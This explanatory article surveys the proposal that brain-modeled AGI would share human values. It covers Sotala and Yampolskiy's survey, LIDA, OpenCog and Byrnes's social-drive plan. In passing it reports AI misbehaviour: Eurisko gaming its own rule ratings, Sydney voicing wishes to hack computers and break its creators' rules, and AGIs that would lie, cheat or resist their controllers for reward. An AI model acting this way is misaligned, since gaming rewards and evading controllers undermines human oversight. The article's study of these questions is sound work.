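# Human-Like AGI: The Proposal That Brain-Modeled AI Would Share Human Values

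## The proposal and how the 2013–2015 survey judged it

Human-like AGI is a proposal to make advanced AI safe by modeling it on the human mind, so that it comes to hold human values much as people do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. An AGI could solve problems by methods no brain uses and pursue goals no person has ever had. Proponents of human-like AGI want to rule that out in the design.

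An AGI is human-like if its learning, thinking or motivation follows the human model. A designer could copy the mind's cognitive architecture, meaning the fixed design of its memory systems, attention and learning rules, and how they interact. A designer could also copy the motivational system, which determines what the mind finds rewarding and so what it comes to want. Brain emulation is a different project, since it would reproduce one particular person's brain in software.

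The idea has no standard statement. Researchers working with neural networks, with cognitive architectures such as LIDA and OpenCog, and with evolved human drives each arrived at a version of it. The more recent *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* takes human social instincts as the starting point for an AGI's motivational system. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) grouped the early versions together and compared them with the other safety proposals of the time. It ranked human-like AGI second among long-term solutions, behind an approach called value learning. Kaj Sotala was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organization concerned with AI risk, and Roman Yampolskiy was at the University of Louisville.

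### Knowing human values and holding them

A powerful AGI could be dangerous without being hostile. Extra resources help with almost any goal, so an AGI that gives human survival no weight might take what people need to live. Sotala and Yampolskiy think that existing moral theories are too simple to cover everything people care about, a claim they call the complexity of value thesis. Programming an AGI to follow one of these theories might therefore not make it safe. In one of their examples, a machine told to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible might alter people's brains until they wanted only what was easiest to supply.

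An AGI capable of doing that would very likely also understand that nobody had wanted it. A good swindler knows what the victim hopes for and fears, and uses that knowledge to make the fraud work better. An AGI could likewise learn human values as facts about a species and accurately predict which of its actions would horrify people, without being deterred by the prediction. For the prediction to deter it, its motivational system must make it averse to people's horror. Most people have this kind of aversion, and find another person's distress unpleasant in itself, before they have worked out whether it affects them.

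Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the proposal as "building AGIs that can learn human values by virtue of being similar to humans", where "learn" could mean coming to know those values or coming to hold them. A network that sorts moral cases as people do has some knowledge of human values, but whether it holds them depends on what the rest of the system does with its judgments. So a design that copies only human learning and thinking still needs some account of why the AGI would care about what it has learned.

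### The argument in four steps

The survey contains no formal argument for the proposal, only the remark that human-inspired designs "would intuitively seem the most capable of learning human values". The following is a reconstruction of the reasoning behind that intuition:

1. Human values come from the mental design that humans share, together with the experience they have.
2. A mind with a similar design and similar experience will form similar values.
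3. Values that similar to human ones are safe enough.
4. Engineers can achieve the required similarity, and the AGI will keep it over time.

The proposal is appealing because people raise children without writing out a complete definition of human values. If the argument works, AGI designers can skip the definition too, and so avoid the difficulty described in the complexity of value thesis.

Few people would dispute that human values come from some mixture of inborn design and experience, but it is unclear which features of the design matter. The layout of human memory might be irrelevant to morality and a single innate drive indispensable, or the reverse. A designer who doesn't know which features matter has to copy more than necessary or risk leaving out something vital. Sotala and Yampolskiy leave open what would be "human-like enough". Experience matters too, so an AGI with well-copied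 drives but no body, parents or childhood would lack part of what forms values in people.

The inference from similar minds to similar values also assumes that slight differences in design or upbringing would not produce very different values. If they did, a close copy of a human mind would be little better than a distant one. Whether human values are safe enough depends on what one is trying to prevent, and on whether values that are tolerable in an ordinary person stay tolerable in something much more powerful. The last step combines an engineering claim with a prediction, because an AGI that starts out human-like may later modify itself or lose ground to rivals that were never human-like.

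### Where the survey places it

The assessment went through several versions. Sotala, Yampolskiy and Luke Muehlhauser put an early draft online for a week of public comment and said it judged the proposals from an "SI-ish point of view". SI was the Singularity Institute, MIRI's former name. MIRI then issued the survey as a technical report under two authors' names. In the July 2013 announcement, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Sotala described an 82-page report with more than 250 references and claimed the vast majority of the writing. *Physica Scripta* published its version online in December 2014 and in its January 2015 issue. In *Academic Papers*, Sotala lists two 2017 book chapters as reprints "with some minor edits". The chapter on responses still presents value learning and human-like design as the most promising long-term proposals.

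A 2015 corrigendum to the journal version changed only the reference list, where several runs of entries had been in the wrong order. For example, the citation number for Bill Hibbard's retraction of an earlier safety proposal had pointed to another of his papers.

Sotala and Yampolskiy sort the proposals into three groups. Societal proposals include regulating or banning AGI research. External constraints confine an AGI or use other systems to police it. Internal constraints build safety into the AGI itself, and human-like AGI belongs here because its safety is supposed to come from the AGI's own values.

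Within the internal constraints the authors use a division due to Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who write on machine ethics. A top-down approach starts from a specified ethical theory and tries to build a system that implements it. A bottom-up approach tries to evolve or simulate the mechanisms that give rise to human moral decisions, and hybrid approaches combine the two. Human-like AGI is the subject of section 5.3.4, under the bottom-up and hybrid approaches, where it follows three others:

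- **Evolutionary invariants** are traits that would survive competition among AGIs and would also lead them to treat humans well.
- **Evolved morality** means breeding AGIs by algorithm and selecting in each generation for moral behavior as well as intelligence.
- **Reinforcement learning** means rewarding an AGI for ethical choices and letting it work out the underlying rules.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's general objection to pure bottom-up methods is that good behavior in tests guarantees little elsewhere. An AGI may act as a decent person would while different processes drive its behavior, and the difference may only show in a situation the tests did not cover. In an example they borrow from Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, an AGI accepts that painlessly killing someone who will die within a microsecond anyway is no crime if some other good comes of it. The rule may sound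 harmless to people because they have never met a being that can redefine its own clock. An AGI that could redefine millennia as seconds might apply the rule to everyone alive.

Proponents of human-like AGI can offer a reply to this complaint that isn't available for the other three. They aim to reproduce the processes behind human behavior, and if they succeed, the AGI's concepts and motives should carry over to new situations roughly as a person's would. But the reply holds only to the extent that the AGI reproduces those processes. A system that only imitates human moral judgments has the same problem as any other system trained to pass tests.

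### Value learning, the rival approach

Value learning means designing an AI to infer what people value and act on it. Sotala and Yampolskiy list it among the top-down approaches, although the designer supplies a procedure for discovering the values rather than most of their content. In Tim Freeman's version, an algorithm observes people's behavior, infers their preferences as a utility function (a rule that scores each possible outcome), and then tries to satisfy everyone's preferences. Daniel Dewey's version gives the AGI an initial probability distribution over the utility functions that humans might have, and the AGI looks for those that best match human preferences.

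An AGI could know human values without holding them. Value learning addresses this by making the AGI's goal refer to those values. A conventional AGI might learn that people dread being reprogrammed and do nothing with that fact, whereas the fact would change what a working value learner is trying to achieve. A value learner doesn't need sympathy or a human-like mind, but its designers have to specify exactly what it should look for.

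Human desires are hard to specify. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that they change over time and violate the axioms that a coherent utility function requires. Several competing systems in the brain seem to drive human choices, and only some of them resemble utility functions. People also have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug but also want to stop wanting it, and an AGI that inferred preferences directly from behavior would supply the drug.

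Difficulties of this kind led to value extrapolation, a version of value learning that asks what people would want if they were better informed. The best-known form is Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown closer to the people we wish we were. The survey considers the idea important but far from workable. On one interpretation, an AGI would have to model the values of everyone on Earth, and then how those values would develop as people interacted, became more intelligent and chose which of their values to keep. It would also have to behave safely before it had enough computing power to do this. There may also be several valid ways to define the extrapolation, with no objective grounds for preferring one.

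### The verdict

In section 5.3.5, Sotala and Yampolskiy say they are "generally very skeptical about pure bottom-up methods", which they think give only crude control over an AGI's goals. Evolutionary invariants seem to them unable to preserve the complexity of human values, and perhaps even human survival. They consider reinforcement learning safe only as long as the AGI cannot change its environment against its controllers' will. They offer no separate argument against evolved morality and reject it on their general objection to bottom-up methods. They conclude that none of the three seems workable.

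The survey is less critical of human-like AGI. It says the approach "might have some promise", depending on how fragile human values are, that is, on how much harm a small error in an AGI's values would do. If designers could make the AGI's reasoning sufficiently human-like, it might remain relatively safe, though less safe than a well-executed AGI based on value extrapolation. The survey's conclusion, section 6, ranks ways to guarantee the safety of AGIs that act freely. Value learning seems the most reliable "if it could be made to work", and human-like architecture is a possible alternative, less reliable but possibly easier to build.

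The survey says that value extrapolation could preserve human values most fully, but may prove intractable or impossible to formalize. Human-like architectures seem easier to construct because engineers can copy mechanisms that already exist in the brain, but a copy exact enough to reproduce human values reliably seems hard to build. These two remarks about human-like AGI are compatible. Copying some brain mechanisms may well be easier than formalizing what humanity would want on reflection, while copying the right ones accurately enough might require an extensive understanding of the brain, as the survey says elsewhere.

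They object that a small departure from the human design could produce values most people would reject. They also point out that some humans reason their way to conclusions such as that human extinction is desirable, and that people abuse power and can change greatly after small injuries. Finally, they argue that a brain-like system may be hard to upgrade or to keep beneficial during upgrades, and that less human designs may outcompete it.

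Sotala and Yampolskiy base their ranking on argument. They report no experiment that compares the two approaches and assign no probability to either, and their wording ("seems", "possibly") is suitably cautious. The ranking also covers only reliability, while someone choosing between research programs would want to know more than that. The chance that an approach delivers a safe AGI is the chance that somebody completes it in time, multiplied by the chance that the completed system is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that value learning had a 20% chance of completion and a 90% chance of being safe if completed, and that human-like AGI had a 50% chance of each. Value learning would be much more reliable but less likely to deliver a safe AGI, at 18% against 25%. Other numbers consistent with the survey's ranking would reverse this result, so the ranking is a weak reason to neglect human-like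 AGI.

The authors' background also matters when weighing the survey's judgment. The "SI-ish" viewpoint of the early draft was that of the institute that had published Yudkowsky's proposal for extrapolated volition, and the idea that human values are complex and fragile was central to Yudkowsky's writing on AI risk. A reader who thinks human values are more robust has less reason to accept the gap in reliability between the two approaches. Sotala's later papers include *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (2016), which takes up the approach that the survey had ranked first.

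The case for human-like AGI also depends on what counts as success, and Sotala and Yampolskiy set a modest standard. They want to secure some very basic values, such as avoiding unnecessary suffering, preserving humanity and forbidding forced brain reprogramming, which they believe the vast majority of humans would agree with. They don't claim that present human values are ideal or unchanging, or that the values of other sentient beings are unimportant. An AGI could meet this standard while disagreeing with most people about politics, religion or art. That somewhat favors the human-like approach, because the special advantage of value extrapolation is that it might preserve human values as fully as possible, which is much more than the standard requires. But a human-like AGI would need to have every one of the basic values, and it would fail if it resembled people in nearly every respect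 but lacked their aversion to causing suffering.

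## Learning morality with human-like learning and thinking

Some versions of the proposal copy how people learn and think but barely address the innate drives that make people care about one another. The simplest versions use artificial neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections. The most ambitious versions use complete cognitive architectures, in which moral decisions draw on the same memory and attention as any other decision.

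### Learning from cases and from practice

To teach a network moral distinctions, a designer uses numbers to represent details of each case, such as who did what to whom and why, and labels the case acceptable or unacceptable. The network produces a verdict, and a training algorithm adjusts the connections to bring the verdict closer to the label. After many rounds, the designer tests the network on new cases. If it classifies them as people would, it has learned something general without being given a moral rule.

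This possibility interests philosophers because of particularism, the view that sound moral judgment doesn't depend on general principles. Jonathan Dancy, who defends this view, suggested that neural networks might show how a mind could make moral judgments without principles. Guarini explored the suggestion in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), using a network that learned from cases alone. The simulations indicated that such a network might be able to classify nontrivial cases, but that reclassifying them was harder.

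People often reclassify cases. Someone may approve of an act, hear of a similar one that seems plainly wrong, and then reconsider the first. To do this, they have to notice what the two cases share and decide that it matters more than they had believed. A network that only maps cases to verdicts has no step for revising its earlier verdicts, so it copies only part of human moral learning.

Guarini later used further networks, in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, to question Dancy's suggestion. The argument relies on contributory standards, which count for or against an act without settling the matter. For example, breaking a promise counts against an act, but other reasons may outweigh it. Guarini treats such standards as attempts to say how two cases are alike. If a trained network also groups cases by these similarities, it may have acquired something close to principles without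 being taught them. That would be useful for safety, because engineers could look for the standards and check them.

Wallach and Allen connected this kind of learning with virtue ethics, the tradition that puts good character ahead of rules and consequences. As Sotala and Yampolskiy summarize the argument, nobody can fully define a virtue, so the tradition has always expected people to acquire them through habit and practice. A machine that learned enough like a human might acquire the same behavior from the same kind of practice.

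The philosopher Paul Churchland (1998) had already sketched an account of moral knowledge and learning in neural-network terms. He warned that a good theory of the brain would explain only how people produce and use things like a theory of distributive justice or a body of criminal law, and would not itself amount to either. The virtue argument has a similar limit, because a child who grows up among thieves also learns by habit and practice. A designer who copies the human learning process still has to choose the teachers, the cases and the feedback, and has to give the machine some reason to care about its teachers' approval.

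### One moral decision in LIDA

In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010) call Guarini's network and similar experiments rudimentary. They think a moral machine needs many faculties working together, but they also think many moral decisions need no special moral faculty. Their example is LIDA, a cognitive architecture that Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis developed from IDA, a working program that found new postings for US sailors.

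LIDA is a version of global workspace theory, the psychologist Bernard Baars's account of consciousness. According to Baars, the brain runs many specialized processes at once. Groups of these processes compete for attention, and the winning group's information becomes available to all the others. LIDA turns this into a repeating cycle, which Franklin's group thinks takes about 300 milliseconds in humans. Because the cycles overlap, five to ten of them can occur every second. A cycle runs as follows:

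1. Detectors pick out simple features of what the agent senses, and perceptual memory recognizes objects, situations and feelings.
2. These enter a workspace and call up related memories. Small programs combine everything into a model of the current situation.
3. Attention codelets, small programs that each watch for a particular kind of information, form coalitions around parts of the model. The coalitions compete.
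4. LIDA broadcasts the contents of the winning coalition to the whole system, which also learns from them.
5. The broadcast activates stored templates for actions that suit the situation. LIDA selects one action and carries it out.

Each feeling in LIDA is either positive or negative, and a strong one helps its coalition win the competition and makes certain actions more likely. Feelings are LIDA's only source of motivation, so its values consist of the feelings it has come to associate with people, objects and actions.

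Wallach and colleagues describe an employee who has learned to use Photoshop, an expensive image editor, at work and feels the urge to copy it onto a home computer. An attention codelet called a proposer brings the idea to consciousness. Because the situation is new, the agent has no ready response and begins to deliberate. It starts a timer and writes the proposal into the workspace. Copying is associated with stealing, so the proposal cues the rule "thou shalt not steal" from memory. An objector codelet then forms a coalition around the thought that copying would be stealing. When this coalition wins a later cycle, the timer stops and resets. A supporter codelet then brings up the thought that the employee would use the program for company work, and the timer starts again. The next objection is that the employee would also use it for personal projects.

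If the timer runs out before a new objection appears, the agent will almost certainly copy the program. To help keep the argument from going on forever, a codelet loses some strength each time it reaches consciousness, and the timer runs for a little less time after each restart. A strong proposal therefore outlasts weak objections, but when a strong rule outlasts a weak proposal, the agent has to think of something more acceptable, such as asking the company for a second license.

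Wallach and colleagues don't say whether the employee copies the program. LIDA's design doesn't determine the choice, which depends on how strongly past experience has reinforced the rule and the temptation. They call LIDA "morally neutral" and accept that a LIDA agent might act on strong impulses without considering what others need.

LIDA also has a counterpart to learning virtue by practice. If the rule against stealing keeps coming up in similar cases, LIDA can form the narrower idea that one shouldn't copy software without a license, and link it to negative feelings. The idea then suppresses the proposal to copy the program before deliberation starts, much as an honest person doesn't consider every opportunity for theft. But the same kind of learning can produce prejudice by attaching negative feelings to people outside the agent's own group. LIDA also learns by comparing the result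 of an action with the result it predicted. An agent that correctly expected to get away with copying the program might well become more inclined to do it again, unless its predictions had included the moral outcome.

The Photoshop case describes how a finished system would work, but in 2010 Franklin's group had implemented only parts of LIDA. Someone still had to design the attention codelets that would detect morally relevant information. LIDA also had no theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe and intend. Without this ability, an agent could recall a rule against stealing but would have trouble working out that a colleague felt betrayed.

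### What an upgrade could do

Sotala and Yampolskiy object that good behavior in a system like LIDA depends on the right coalitions of moral codelets winning every time, which could be very difficult or impossible to ensure after drastic changes to the system. Suppose engineers gave the Photoshop agent a much better planner. The agent would think of more proposals, with better arguments for each, while the rule against stealing stayed as strong as before. The rule would lose more often, even though engineers who inspected the agent's memory would find it intact.

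Wallach and colleagues consider replaceable parts one of LIDA's advantages. Engineers can swap in a better memory module, for example, as long as its inputs and outputs suit the rest of the system. That compatibility would keep LIDA running, but it wouldn't ensure the same balance between proposals and objections. Designers could give certain moral objections an absolute veto. That would fit the hybrid systems Wallach and colleagues expect to be necessary, in which explicit principles check the choices that learning produces. But then they would have to write down adequate principles, which proponents of human-like AGI had hoped to avoid.

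The objection is weaker if the changes are gradual. People's skills and memories change a great deal over a lifetime, yet many people keep roughly the same morals, perhaps because they keep practicing them and others keep correcting them. An AGI that improved in small steps, with time to relearn in between, might also keep its morals. But its developers might not allow that time, since they would often profit from a faster upgrade.

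### Moral development in Novamente and OpenCog

The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel took more from developmental psychology. In 2008 Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj suggested ways for Novamente, a proprietary version of the open-source OpenCog system, to go through stages of moral development as people do. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, set out four of them:

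- **Pre-ethical:** The agent shows no consistent regard for others, and its empathy is erratic.
- **Conventional:** It understands the Golden Rule and has some sense of fairness. It empathizes mostly with those who resemble it.
- **Mature:** It uses reason to extend empathy to unfamiliar people, and to decide when empathy should guide its actions.
- **Enlightened:** It has compassion for all sentient beings and is open to revising even its deepest moral beliefs.

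The theory draws on Lawrence Kohlberg's work on reasoning about justice and Carol Gilligan's on empathy and relationships. Goertzel and Bugaj held that an agent has to integrate the two to reach the mature stage. Goertzel and Pitt went further and asked for six kinds of ethical ability, one for each type of memory in their account of the mind. They then looked for a counterpart to each in OpenCog:

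| Type of memory | Ethical ability | Counterpart in OpenCog |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic (past events) | Judging a situation by similar earlier ones | Practice scenarios with a teacher whose approval the system at first seeks |
| Sensorimotor | Feeling what another person feels by mirroring it | A perceptual interface that draws attention to another agent's emotional state |
| Declarative (facts) | Reasoned moral judgment | Stored ethical knowledge, applied with probabilistic logic |
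| Procedural (skills) | Doing right by habit | New action programs modeled on those used in similar ethical situations |
| Attentional | Noticing ethical considerations at the right time | Slowly fading patterns of attention, formed during ethical teaching |
| Intentional (goals) | Managing one's own goals | Explicit goals, along with implicit ones in habitual patterns of activity |

The teaching would follow the stages. Goertzel and Pitt think abstract lessons about justice would be little use to an AGI that hadn't yet learned to share with its peers. They also want the AGI to see its teachers live by their own principles, since its memories of their conduct might otherwise clash with what they told it. Bugaj and Goertzel, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, likewise wanted an AGI to have a coherent system of principles and to see examples of them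 in its own experience.

Goertzel and Pitt don't report testing the stages or the memory-based scheme. They planned to have human players teach OpenCog characters in a shared game world. The characters' motives at the time included maintaining their energy, reducing uncertainty and seeking company. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that they hadn't chosen these motives to promote friendliness.

They also advise against copying human motivation closely. They argue that human empathy is rooted in bodily experience, such as an infant's physical contact with its parents, which a robot or chat program would lack. They prefer to give the AGI a few explicit, stable top-level goals from which it would derive the rest. OpenCog would then come to know human values in a fairly human way, but if it adopted them, it would do so because of its engineered goal system.

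### Language models and the neuroscientists' reply

Large language models have since learned a great deal about morality from examples. They are trained on enormous amounts of human writing and can explain, in terms most people would recognize, why an employee shouldn't copy the office software. Their artificial neurons are inspired by biology, but the models have no competing codelets and don't go through a childhood. Human-like moral judgments therefore don't seem to require a human-like cognitive architecture, which removes one reason for building one.

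However, such judgments are weak evidence of what a model would do, as they are for any system trained to pass tests. A model might condemn theft only because a person probably would at that point in a text. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* gives the example of Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft's search engine Bing offered in early 2023. Sydney told a *New York Times* columnist that it wanted to hack computers and break its creators' rules, then declared its love and urged him to leave his wife. People write such things too, so those statements don't establish Sydney's motives either.

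The essay's author, who has also co-written a preprint on the subject, expects neuroscience to help make AI safe. People can usually tell the purpose of even an ambiguous instruction, and can balance several rewards while carrying it out. The author attributes these abilities to brain mechanisms for theory of mind, interpreting language in context and understanding social norms. Engineers could copy those mechanisms without reproducing the whole brain.

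Copying human learning and thinking might help most in unusual cases. Noise too faint for a person to see can make an image classifier label a chihuahua as a microwave, and according to the essay, larger datasets and more computing power have not solved the problem. Language models have similar weaknesses. A trivial change in the description of a moral case might reverse a machine's verdict if the machine relies on features that people ignore. A system that relied on the same features as the brain might be harder to fool.

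The author also suggests that methods from neuroscience could help engineers understand the internal structure of AI systems. These methods could provide evidence about a system's motives that its moral judgments alone don't, and they would work on AI systems that are nothing like a brain.

The main difficulty is that neuroscientists don't yet understand the mechanisms they would like to copy. The open questions listed in The Transmitter include how people resist misleading inputs, how they balance competing rewards, and how they simulate other minds to cooperate. An answer to the last question could give an AGI a much better grasp of what people want, but whether the AGI would help them depends on what it finds rewarding.

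## Building in human-like social drives

Some researchers would copy the human motivational system first. *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines* (Waser, 2010) describes a layered design based on humans and "lesser creatures". The top layer is a fixed, abstract goal meant to be best for everyone, including the machines. The bottom layer consists of reflexive sensations and emotions, meant to keep behavior reasonably correct even if the machine is immature, malfunctioning or sabotaged.

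Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, argued for staying close to the human design because people understand minds like their own much better than other possible minds, and so have a better chance of foreseeing where such a design might go wrong. Waser took the top-level goal from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that morality serves to regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible. Waser didn't trust reasoning alone to serve this goal, because people often use reasoning to justify what benefits them. Guilt and shame, by contrast, restrain people partly because nobody can switch them off.

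A program might be able to change its own drives. Eurisko, a discovery program from the early 1980s, rated its own rules by how useful they were. One rule got almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Eurisko's creator, Douglas Lenat, eventually had to protect some of the code from changes by the rest of the program. Waser also wanted an AGI to be unable to change its moral emotions. One of these would be a reluctance to become so powerful that it had no equals. But Waser rejected the idea that human needs should take priority over those of machines, so an AGI of this kind wouldn't necessarily put people first.

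Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, look further back in evolution, to emotions that humans share with other mammals. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, list seven emotional systems: play, panic or grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. They treat these as the first layer of human values, followed by human elaborations such as storytelling and gift giving, and then by what deliberation and thousands of years of culture have added. They mainly hope that an AI with this head start would need fewer examples to learn what people value, and so would do less damage while learning. That is closer to value learning than to installing the drives themselves. A designer who did want to install mammalian drives would have to be selective, since the list includes rage.

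### A learning system and its reward function

Steven Byrnes, who wrote *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, has a much more detailed account of which drives to copy. He works on safety at Astera, where some of his colleagues are trying to build brain-like AGI.

In Byrnes's model, the cortex and related areas form a system that learns concepts and plans from experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem steer this system with innate drives, which act as a reward function. A reward function is a rule that scores the agent's situation or thoughts, so that eating when hungry, for example, scores well. The agent gradually comes to want whatever it associates with a good score, including things the drives did not evolve to reward. In this model, innate circuits lead many people to find some altruistic acts rewarding, but the concept of altruism is not itself innate.

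A brain-like AGI would also have a reward function, which its programmers could write however they liked. Byrnes considers this by far their best opportunity to influence what the AGI wants. He expects that, by default, it would lie and cheat in pursuit of its rewards, with no concern for human welfare.

Byrnes distinguishes two ways to do better. Designers of a "controlled" AGI choose a goal, such as inventing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and try to make the AGI pursue it. This approach includes value learning. Designers of a "social-instinct" AGI give it edited versions of human social drives instead of choosing its final goals. Their confidence in it depends on understanding how those drives produce goals. Byrnes has recommended research on both approaches, but he is now much more pessimistic about the controlled one.

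His main reason for hope is that humans exist. If people can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and if people can't, humanity is in trouble whatever it builds. This shows at most that a suitable set of drives is possible, not that engineers would find it.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes would start from two drives. Sympathy Reward applies when the AGI thinks about the feelings of someone it regards as a friend. It gets positive reward if it believes the friend feels pleasure and negative reward if it believes they feel displeasure, so it learns to want its friends to be happy. Approval Reward is the same mechanism in the special case where the friend is thinking about the AGI, so the AGI learns to want people to like it, admire it, and credit it for helping them.

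Approval Reward can also affect behavior when nobody is watching. For example, a man whose friends admire wine experts enjoys talking to his friends about wine. Later he enjoys imagining their admiration, and eventually he takes pride in being a wine expert. Byrnes thinks people come to take pride in honesty and helpfulness in a similar way, and that this pride can motivate them even when they could get away with behaving badly.

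Both drives have a counterpart for enemies, which makes people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick a fight. Byrnes would leave these counterparts out by making the AGI classify everybody as a friend. He thinks sympathy for the victims would still be reason enough for it to stand up to bullies. But he also thinks sympathizing involves briefly simulating another person's emotions, which an AGI lacking a major human emotion might do badly. It might therefore need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training.

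Sympathy Reward would be dangerous on its own. It rewards the AGI for believing that people feel good, whether or not they chose what makes them feel that way. A powerful AGI with no other social drive might put everyone on a heroin drip, or replace humanity with something that could feel more pleasure. Approval Reward works against this, because it leads the AGI to respect other people's preferences and take pride in following social norms.

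An AGI that wanted immediate approval would tell people what they wanted to hear, and one that wanted their eventual approval might brainwash them. Byrnes would therefore like the AGI to take pride in being honest, and he suspects this pride is more reliable when it comes from something the AGI already enjoys. For example, an AGI with an innate dislike of confusion might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in doing the same. He says he is still unsure about parts of this mechanism.

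The two drives also have to be in balance. Very weak sympathy would have no effect, and very strong sympathy would lead to the heroin drip. Byrnes infers that some strengths in between should work, though he doesn't know which. But there may be no workable strength, if any sympathy strong enough to have an effect would also override everything else.

### Connecting rewards to other people's feelings

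Programmers write the reward function before the AGI has learned anything. A rule that rewards a robot for charging its battery can refer to a voltage sensor, but no sensor detects that a friend is disappointed. The AGI would presumably form a concept of disappointment as it learned about people. That concept would be a pattern somewhere in a large network, and the reward function would have no way of finding it. Byrnes has not solved this problem, but he considers three approaches:

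- **Copy the biology.** The AGI has human-like emotions, learns to recognize them in itself, and applies the same concepts to other people.
- **Find the concepts afterward.** The AGI watches a great deal of video until it can predict people's reactions. Engineers then search its network for the concepts of emotions and label them.
- **Build the concepts by hand.** Byrnes doubts that this makes sense, because the hard part is how an emotion relates to everything else in the world, which the AGI has to learn.

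Byrnes leans toward the second approach, but engineers would have to decide how long to keep correcting the labels. If they never stopped, the AGI would eventually face situations, perhaps involving new technology, in which the corrections no longer matched what the engineers intended. If they stopped, the AGI's understanding of the world would keep changing, and the old labels would gradually lose their meaning. All three approaches would benefit from a comprehensive model of human emotions, which doesn't exist.

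The AGI would also have to use these concepts when it encountered people. Byrnes suggests adding detectors for human faces and voices and mildly rewarding the AGI for paying attention to people, although this raises the question of who it would think deserves concern. Videos could be enough for Sympathy Reward, but Approval Reward would require people who react to the AGI itself, for instance by thanking it for solving a problem.

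### Why a loving upbringing is not enough

These drives are hard to build, but Byrnes thinks that raising an AGI in a loving family would fail without them. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth with affection and gentle discipline, and some of the animals later inflicted terrible injuries. Children respond differently because they have different innate drives, including some that make their parents' approval rewarding. An AGI that wanted only paperclips would mainly learn from its parents how to get more paperclips.

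Yudkowsky similarly argued that a child's tendency to become kind when treated kindly is part of the human design, so programmers would have to build that tendency into an AGI. He thought it might even be easier to make the AGI kind regardless of its upbringing. The lessons that Goertzel and Pitt planned for OpenCog also require a built-in social drive, because they rely on the system wanting its teacher's approval.

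Byrnes accepts that experience matters. Children from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect can do lasting harm. But an AGI that never stopped learning would spend most of its existence outside its early training environment. Its habits might change, as grown children's do after years in a distant city, until they depended mostly on its drives and current surroundings. Its early training would matter more if it soon did something irreversible, such as modifying itself to preserve the desires it had at the time.

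### Byrnes's plan and his forecast

Byrnes designed his plan for a scenario in which one group already has a powerful brain-like AGI that cares nothing for people, others will have one within a year or two, and attempts to pause AI development have failed. He would give the AGI human-like social drives and a strong desire to find the truth. It would then study how to protect the world from a hostile superintelligence and tell people what it concluded.

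In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he writes that he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but that every alternative he can think of seems worse. The AGI might have the wrong motives or fail to find an answer. Even if it gave good advice, people might not believe it, especially if it recommended something drastic. His pessimism is partly about politics and the lack of time, so it is not an estimate of how likely an AGI with these two drives would be to treat people well.

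### Two experiments on concern for others

Researchers have used small artificial agents to test the much simpler question of whether an agent will help another just because it knows what the other needs, or only if that need affects its own reward.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) based their first test on monkeys that shared food through a mesh. One agent could reach the food and the other couldn't. Each had either high or low energy. At every step, an agent with high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, where it stayed until it ate. The agent with the food could eat it or pass it to its partner. The episode ended if either agent had low energy for ten steps in a row.

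The agents were homeostatic, meaning that they earned reward by keeping their internal state close to a healthy level. Yoshida and Man trained four versions of the agent with the food, 20 times each:

- The first responded only to its own energy.
- The second could also observe its partner's energy.
- The third couldn't observe its partner's energy, but its drive to restore its own energy was coupled to its partner's drive, which counted half as much.
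- The fourth had both the observation and the coupling.

The first two versions didn't learn to share, while both coupled versions kept the pair fed. The third passed food often, whether or not its partner needed it. The fourth was better at passing food when its partner's energy was low.

Passing food never improved an agent's own energy, so agents with uncoupled drives had nothing to gain by sharing. The result follows almost directly from how Yoshida and Man defined the reward. A later test was more informative, because the agent had to infer its partner's energy from an outward "expression" of five numbers. It learned to do this from its own energy and expression, both of which it knew. It also had to carry food across a small grid. Pairs survived for an average of about 350 steps when the agent only observed its partner's state, and 2,147 when the drives were coupled without that observation.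 With both, they survived for 2,625 steps when the agent observed the raw expression and 2,812 when it used the inferred energy.

This is a small-scale version of the first approach to Byrnes's problem, in which the AGI learns about emotions from its own. It worked because both agents expressed their energy levels by the same rule. The internal states of an AGI without a human body might be a poor guide to a person's. Yoshida and Man also decided in advance that energy was what mattered, but human welfare has no single measure that a designer could use.

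Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, made the degree of concern adjustable. In active inference, an agent chooses actions that minimize a quantity called expected free energy, written G. In this study, G is essentially the expected payoff with its sign reversed, so lower is better. An agent scores each action as follows:

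G_social = (1 − λ)G_self + λG_other

At λ = 0 the agent considers only itself, and at λ = 1 only its partner. In an invented example where lower scores are better, hoarding food scores 1 for the agent and 5 for its partner, while sharing scores 2 and 1. The combined score is 1 + 4λ for hoarding and 2 − λ for sharing, so sharing is better when λ is greater than 0.2.

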